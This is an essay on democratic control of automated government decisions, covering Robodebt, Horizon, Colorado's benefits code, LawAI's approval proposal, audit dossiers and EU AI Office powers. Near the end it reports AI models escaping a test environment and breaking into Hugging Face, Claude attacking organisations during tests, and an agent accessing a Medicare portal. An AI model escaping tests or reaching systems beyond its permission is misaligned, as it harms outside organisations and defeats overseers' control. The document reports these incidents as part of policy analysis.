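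British banks must normally refund payments that a customer did not authorise, usually by the end of the next working day. That rule is hard to apply when a customer tells a software agent to refill the fridge and it spends £400 on cheese. The customer authorised the agent but did not, in any ordinary sense, authorise that purchase. The bank followed a valid instruction, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

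A sensible rule would make the agent's provider pay for errors of this kind, since it is best placed to prevent them, for example by asking the customer to confirm unusual purchases. The customer would pay if they had confirmed the order. When a fraudster deceives the agent, the bank might share the loss because it can also look for suspicious payments. In any case, because few people will sue over £400, the customer should get a refund first, and the companies can then settle who bears the cost.

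### Harms that money cannot repair

Some wrong decisions do harm that no remedy can undo. The first report of the public inquiry into Horizon, published in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the false shortfalls. Others went to prison. Compensation can support them or their families but cannot return the years they lost. The same is true of a patient who dies while appealing an insurer's refusal, or a child whom officials wrongly remove from home because of a risk score.

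Other harms become irreparable because a particular moment has passed. If a platform removes a candidate's post the day before an election and restores it a week later, the reversal comes too late to affect the vote. A student who misses a year of university because of a wrongly cancelled record can return later, but may have lost a research job to someone else. Even a quick appeal system has to put cases with urgent deadlines first.

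Premise 6 is therefore false for many well-documented financial errors, provided the institution reopens affected cases without waiting for each victim to complain. It is true of deaths and missed elections and, for now, largely true of small losses spread across many people who do not know they have lost anything. Regulators may do better to address these small losses by changing how the market works than by trying to find every victim. Decisions that could kill someone need a check before they take effect.

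## Control of the rules by legislatures and courts

Many checks that apply before a decision are general rules. Parliaments decide who qualifies for a benefit and what an agency must establish before stopping it, and courts can strike down a program that breaks those rules. The seventh and last premise of the sceptical argument is that this control does not make up for weak review, a lack of halts and late remedies.

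### Thousands of clerks or one program

The best reply to the sceptics is that democracies control government by setting mandates, procedures and limits and relying on officials to follow them, and have never reviewed each official act. The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (2023), argues that software may follow such rules more faithfully than people do. An agency with thousands of officials loses some control because some of them misread the rules and a few take bribes. A program has no private interests and applies the same rule everywhere.

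Suppose 5,000 officials each decide 200 claims a year, and one official in 50 misunderstands a rule that affects every claim. Those 100 officials will get 20,000 of the million claims wrong. If one program decides all the claims instead, and has a one-in-50 chance of containing the same mistake, the expected number of errors is also 20,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. A parliament can have the program tested before it is used, which is impossible with 5,000 officials. But if the test misses the mistake, no claimant can point to a neighbour whose claim was decided correctly.

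Coglianese also thinks existing law can accommodate programs that nobody can fully explain. An American agency can fine a food company for storing food at too high a temperature without explaining how a thermometer works, as long as the thermometer is accurate. The agency could defend its use of an algorithm in a similar way, by stating the algorithm's goal and showing that the algorithm meets it at least as well as the old process did. A learning algorithm also needs a goal stated in mathematical terms, which might lead legislatures to write clearer laws.

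A program that applies its rules uniformly applies the law only if its designers keep to the statute. In 2022 the Australian parliament required a human to consider job seekers' circumstances, but the program went on cancelling payments under the old rule for two years.

### What a statute leaves to the programmer

Statutes leave many questions open, and someone has to settle them before a computer can apply the law. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, argues that programmers routinely change rules when they translate them into code. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits found in neither federal nor state law.

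American law normally gives people a hearing when an agency decides their case, and a chance to comment when it makes a general rule. Citron argues that an automated system decides cases and makes rules at the same time, without either protection. The public never saw Colorado's 900 rules as proposals, and someone who got a hearing would have had trouble finding the rule that had counted against them.

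Courts decide how much procedure an agency owes someone partly by weighing the procedure's benefit against its cost. If an expert charges $50,000 to examine a program and the disputed benefit is worth $3,000, a court is unlikely to require the examination. If the same fault affects 1,000 people, the examination costs $50 per person. Citron observes that the test handles such shared faults badly, because the cost arises in the first case while the benefit builds up over all the others.

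An agency can also change policy by changing which options its software can recommend. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a program that recommended whether to detain or release people while their cases were pending. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* recounts that ICE removed the option to recommend release, and that detention outcomes changed. Officials could still release people without that recommendation.

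The need to automate policies can influence which ones officials adopt. A legal aid worker cited by Citron said that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate. A court cannot correct this, because choosing a simpler policy is lawful.

A legislature could guard against mistranslation by attaching worked cases to a statute and barring the agency from using any program that gets them wrong. One case might be a job seeker who missed an interview because of illness. This would take little work and would have exposed the Australian fault before the 2022 amendment took effect, but it would catch only the mistakes legislators had thought of.

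### Rules that no one wrote

An expert could at least read Colorado's code, but a model that has learned from past cases contains no text that states its rule. Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the reasons for an advanced model's decision exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activity inside the model that people cannot yet interpret.

Coglianese's thermometer is a weaker precedent here because an inspector can check one thermometer against another, but there is no equally definite test for whether someone is too disabled to work. Officials disagree about hard cases, and a model trained on their past decisions learns their mistakes as well as their good judgment.

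Legislatures can still decide how such a model's estimates are used. Suppose a program estimates the probability that a claimant qualifies for a benefit. The right cutoff for paying depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong refusal is as bad as a wrong payment, the agency should pay when the probability is above 50%. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad, it should pay above 20%. An engineer who chooses 50% because it is the usual setting has made a decision that belongs to the legislature, whose members could make it without knowing anything about neural networks.

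In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) object more broadly that agencies that automate give up the expertise and ability to adapt that led legislatures to grant them wide powers. This describes Robodebt well but is too sweeping as a general claim. A model added expertise at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which adopted it to identify patients at high risk of suicide because, as one of the department's own psychiatrists admitted, trained doctors were bad at this.

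### Whether speed favours the executive

A legislature may write good rules too late. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that the designers of the separation of powers expected the executive to act quickly, and legislatures and courts to deliberate. As a result, he argues, power moves to the executive when events speed up. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* applies his argument to present-day governments, in which a few ministers rule by decree while parliaments and courts look like obstacles.

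The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa gives a more general explanation, in which new technology, social change and the pace of daily life speed one another up. He argues that democratic decisions do not keep pace because a varied society needs time to reach agreement, so parliaments increasingly react to changes they once hoped to direct. Van Kersbergen's research proposal *SLOMODEMO* notes the common criticism that theories of social acceleration lack causal and empirical precision. The criticism is fair, because Rosa's theory does not predict how much faster a technology must become before a parliament loses control of it.

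The evidence for Scheuerman's argument is mixed. The American government ended about 5,500 foreign students' records within weeks and without a vote in Congress, which fits the argument, but courts forced it to reverse course almost as fast. Britain's Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions about ten weeks after ministers introduced the bill. In Australia the executive was the slow branch. Parliament had changed the law, and the agencies took more than two years to notice that their program broke it.

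Automation could also strengthen the executive by replacing people who might refuse illegal orders. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that civil servants and soldiers restrain a president because they have consciences and can go to prison for obeying such orders. An AI system built only to obey has neither reason to refuse. In the welfare scandals, civil servants did little to restrain their superiors, who ignored them, but their memos later helped inquiries establish what had happened. An AI system built only to obey would not write such memos.

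### Asking the legislature first

LawAI proposes that Congress approve the most dangerous government uses of AI in advance, much as the Senate confirms department heads. If a few systems come to do most of a department's work, their design matters at least as much as who leads the department.

Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and ban AI from them by default. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a description of it, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could demand changes and would then pass an ordinary law allowing only that system and any modifications Congress chose to permit. Officials who deliberately used an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties. Testing, and probably simpler "narrow" AI,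 would not need a separate vote.

The proposal would have missed all the welfare cases, because its suggested uses do not include benefits and the programs were simple. A wider version might have stopped Robodebt. The Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet left out income averaging, but officials could hardly have left it out of a technical description of the program without lying to parliament.

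The main drawback is the time legislators would need. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 that were "high-impact". If each high-impact use took one day of debate, Congress would need about three years at 150 sitting days a year. It could realistically examine only a handful. If legislators disagreed, the ban would also stay in place, blocking useful systems along with dangerous ones. LawAI accepts that Congress is gridlocked and lacks expertise, and suggests a new office of technical staff, with separate teams for the majority and minority parties.

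Approval might also become a formality when the president's party controls Congress. By 2025 the Senate had voted down only nine Cabinet nominees in its history. But that figure understates the Senate's influence, because other nominees withdrew when they expected to lose. An agency that expected hard questions might similarly withdraw a bad system.

### Authority that expires

LawAI also suggests approvals that expire, and approvals that start small and widen as Congress gains confidence. Normally a program continues until a majority stops it, but a program whose approval expires will end unless a majority renews it.

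An expiry date could have made a large difference to Robodebt. In June 2017 an Australian Senate committee recommended putting the scheme on hold, but the government ignored it. If the scheme's legal authority had lasted only two years from July 2015, the government would have needed votes from other parties to renew it, because it had no majority in the Senate. If those parties had refused, about 230,000 fewer people would have received a demand, assuming demands were sent at a steady rate.

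Legislators often renew powers once an agency has come to rely on them. Sixteen surveillance powers in America's Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress soon made 14 of them permanent. An agency may also be unable to return to its earlier way of working. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) reports that Kentucky withdrew an error-prone fraud detector, but social workers did not recover the skills and tasks they had lost. Expiry dates are therefore safer for powers to cancel or punish than for programs that pay people, who would suffer if parliament missed the deadline.

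### Records, updates and audits

Legislators and judges also need evidence about how a system behaves after they have approved it. Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need expertise to solve complex problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for others to check. American law responded by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons, and these duties accumulated. A recent change to one air pollution limit took three years and drew 700,000 comments.

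Caputo proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" for each important AI system to the official record. The dossier would describe what the system decides, what data it uses, how often it makes errors for different groups, how the agency monitors it, and who is responsible. It would also log every change. People challenging a decision could use gaps in the dossier as evidence.

A change to a model can amount to a change in the law, so a "material" change would require the agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. An agency could test whether a change is material by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past claims. It should count the claims with different results, not just compare approval rates, because if 300 approvals became refusals and 300 refusals became approvals, the rate would stay the same even though 6% of the results had changed.

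Courts would then practise "deference to audit", presuming that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its system properly and independent auditors had verified this. A challenger could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. If the agency lost, a court could order it to repair the system without cancelling every decision, since cancelling them all might leave millions of people waiting.

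These rules would probably have exposed Michigan's fraud detector, because even a small test would have shown that most of its accusations were wrong. They would also have forced ICE to announce that its program no longer recommended release. But the trigger for material changes would not have applied to the Australian cancellations, because the program stayed the same when the law changed. Caputo's rule should be paired with one that requires a new check whenever parliament amends the statute behind a program.

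Audits cost money, and a presumption in the agency's favour could protect a harmful but well-documented system. How well audits work depends largely on who the auditors are. Caputo would combine auditors inside each agency with outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants the supervisor to be independent of the executive, an idea taken from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a separate "control" branch of government. Such independence became harder to arrange in the United States in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. An auditor who answers to Congress is therefore a safer choice there.

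### Courts and people without political power

Voters and legislators have little reason to fix a program that harms only an unpopular minority. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2022) bases a theory of judicial review for AI on this problem, adapting the work of constitutional scholar John Hart Ely. Ely argued in 1980 that judges should normally defer to legislatures but step in when the political process shuts a group out or ignores its interests.

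Katyal sees a parallel in AI, because a group missing from the training data has no influence on the rule the model learns. On this view, courts should look harder at systems that affect such groups, and independent, court-like bodies should review systems that are difficult to challenge in a lawsuit. In one case Katyal describes, a company's secret algorithm cut a severely disabled West Virginia woman's annual Medicaid funds from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. A federal court agreed with her that nobody had told her which factors the algorithm used or why it had reached that figure.

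The theory fits the foreign students well. They could not vote, so neither party had much to gain by defending them, and judges protected them within weeks. It also fits the Dutch parents, because the tax agency's risk model used citizenship as a factor. But a theory about when judges should intervene helps only if they are willing to, and the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years.

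It would help the victims of Robodebt less, because their only common trait was having claimed benefits. Court cases are also slow, and American constitutional rights mostly bind governments, not companies. One of Katyal's models for independent review, the data protection assessment that EU law requires for risky systems, is less independent than the essay suggests, because the organisation that decides how to use the data carries out the assessment itself.

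### Reforms in Australia and Canada

Australia has been slow to turn the lessons of Robodebt into law. In July 2023 the Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and asked the government to consider creating a body to audit them. Three years later, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* that the government was preparing to regulate, under the Attorney-General. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*. According to OPAX's summary, the bill would make agencies assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally stop them from automating discretionary judgments. Its ban on unlawful automation would add little, because Robodebt and the later cancellations were already unlawful. The duty to assess risks would be more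 useful, because it would give outsiders a document to check against the statute.

The government proposed an AI safety regulator in November, after an AI agent gained access to a Medicare data portal (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*).

Canada acted before it had a scandal of this size. Since 2019 its directive on automated decisions has required federal departments to score a system's likely impact, publish the result and consult their lawyers from the start. Systems at the highest level of impact need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. This resembles LawAI's proposal, except that parliament has no vote and ministers can rewrite the directive. The directive might not have stopped Robodebt either, because Australian officials consulted their lawyers and then disregarded the advice. A rule requiring officials to send such advice to a parliamentary committee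 would have been harder to evade, although lawyers might then write more cautiously.

### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The EU can also act against the companies that build the underlying models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, examine the models, and require the providers to reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Providers can also be punished for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

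Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that examiners can ask for a model's source code, and that the Commission can make a company's promises legally binding instead of fining it. But the unit that supervises the riskiest models is small, and one report recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The Commission still prefers to start with informal "compliance dialogues".

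The first serious test involves OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission plans formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

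The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that the Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews also raised this question in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the exemption applies, the Commission's powers would begin only after testing, when these incidents had already happened. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

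Regulators who supervise a model can correct a fault in it before thousands of firms and agencies build on the model. This would not have helped with Robodebt or Michigan's detector, because in each case the fault was in one agency's rule. As with kill switches in markets, the threat to withdraw a model is most credible when the model has good substitutes. Voters have only distant control over this supervision. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole and by a two-thirds majority.

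### What voters can punish

Elections are the last resort when legislatures and courts fail, but voters have to know that something went wrong and whom to blame. The 964 Australians whose payments were unlawfully cancelled amount to about one enrolled voter in 19,000, and many of them could not have known that the law had been broken. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that citizens need a public register of government AI systems, like those in Helsinki and Amsterdam, and journalists and campaign groups to make sense of it. Even informed voters have no alternative if both main parties support the same harmful system.

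Robodebt affected far more people, but they were under 3% of the electorate. The government that ran it was re-elected in May 2019, six months before it conceded that a debt based on averaging had no legal basis. It lost in 2022 to a party that had promised a Royal Commission. Voters had many other reasons for that choice, but the change of government led to the inquiry that made the internal documents public.

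The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, one of the heaviest political penalties any government has faced for wrong decisions of this kind. Two months later the prime minister's party came first again and gained a seat, and he stayed in office. Voters knew what had happened and who was in charge, but enough of them cared more about other issues.

Blame is also hard to assign when a company wrote the program, an agency bought it and a minister approved the budget. Caputo reads several recent Supreme Court decisions, including the one on dismissals, as attempts to make government easier to understand by showing who is responsible. A president who controls every agency can't as easily blame one of them. But Americans have one vote for president, and they can't use it to object to a benefits program while approving of everything else. For most automated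 decisions, then, an election covers too many issues to correct the rule, and it mainly affects who runs the bodies that can.

Premise 7 is wrong about written rules if someone outside the agency compares the program with the statute and has the power to stop the program. It is only partly right about rules that a model learns from data, because legislatures can set goals and error limits for a model they cannot read. It is most persuasive where a decision depends on facts that no rule anticipated, such as why a particular job seeker missed her interview.
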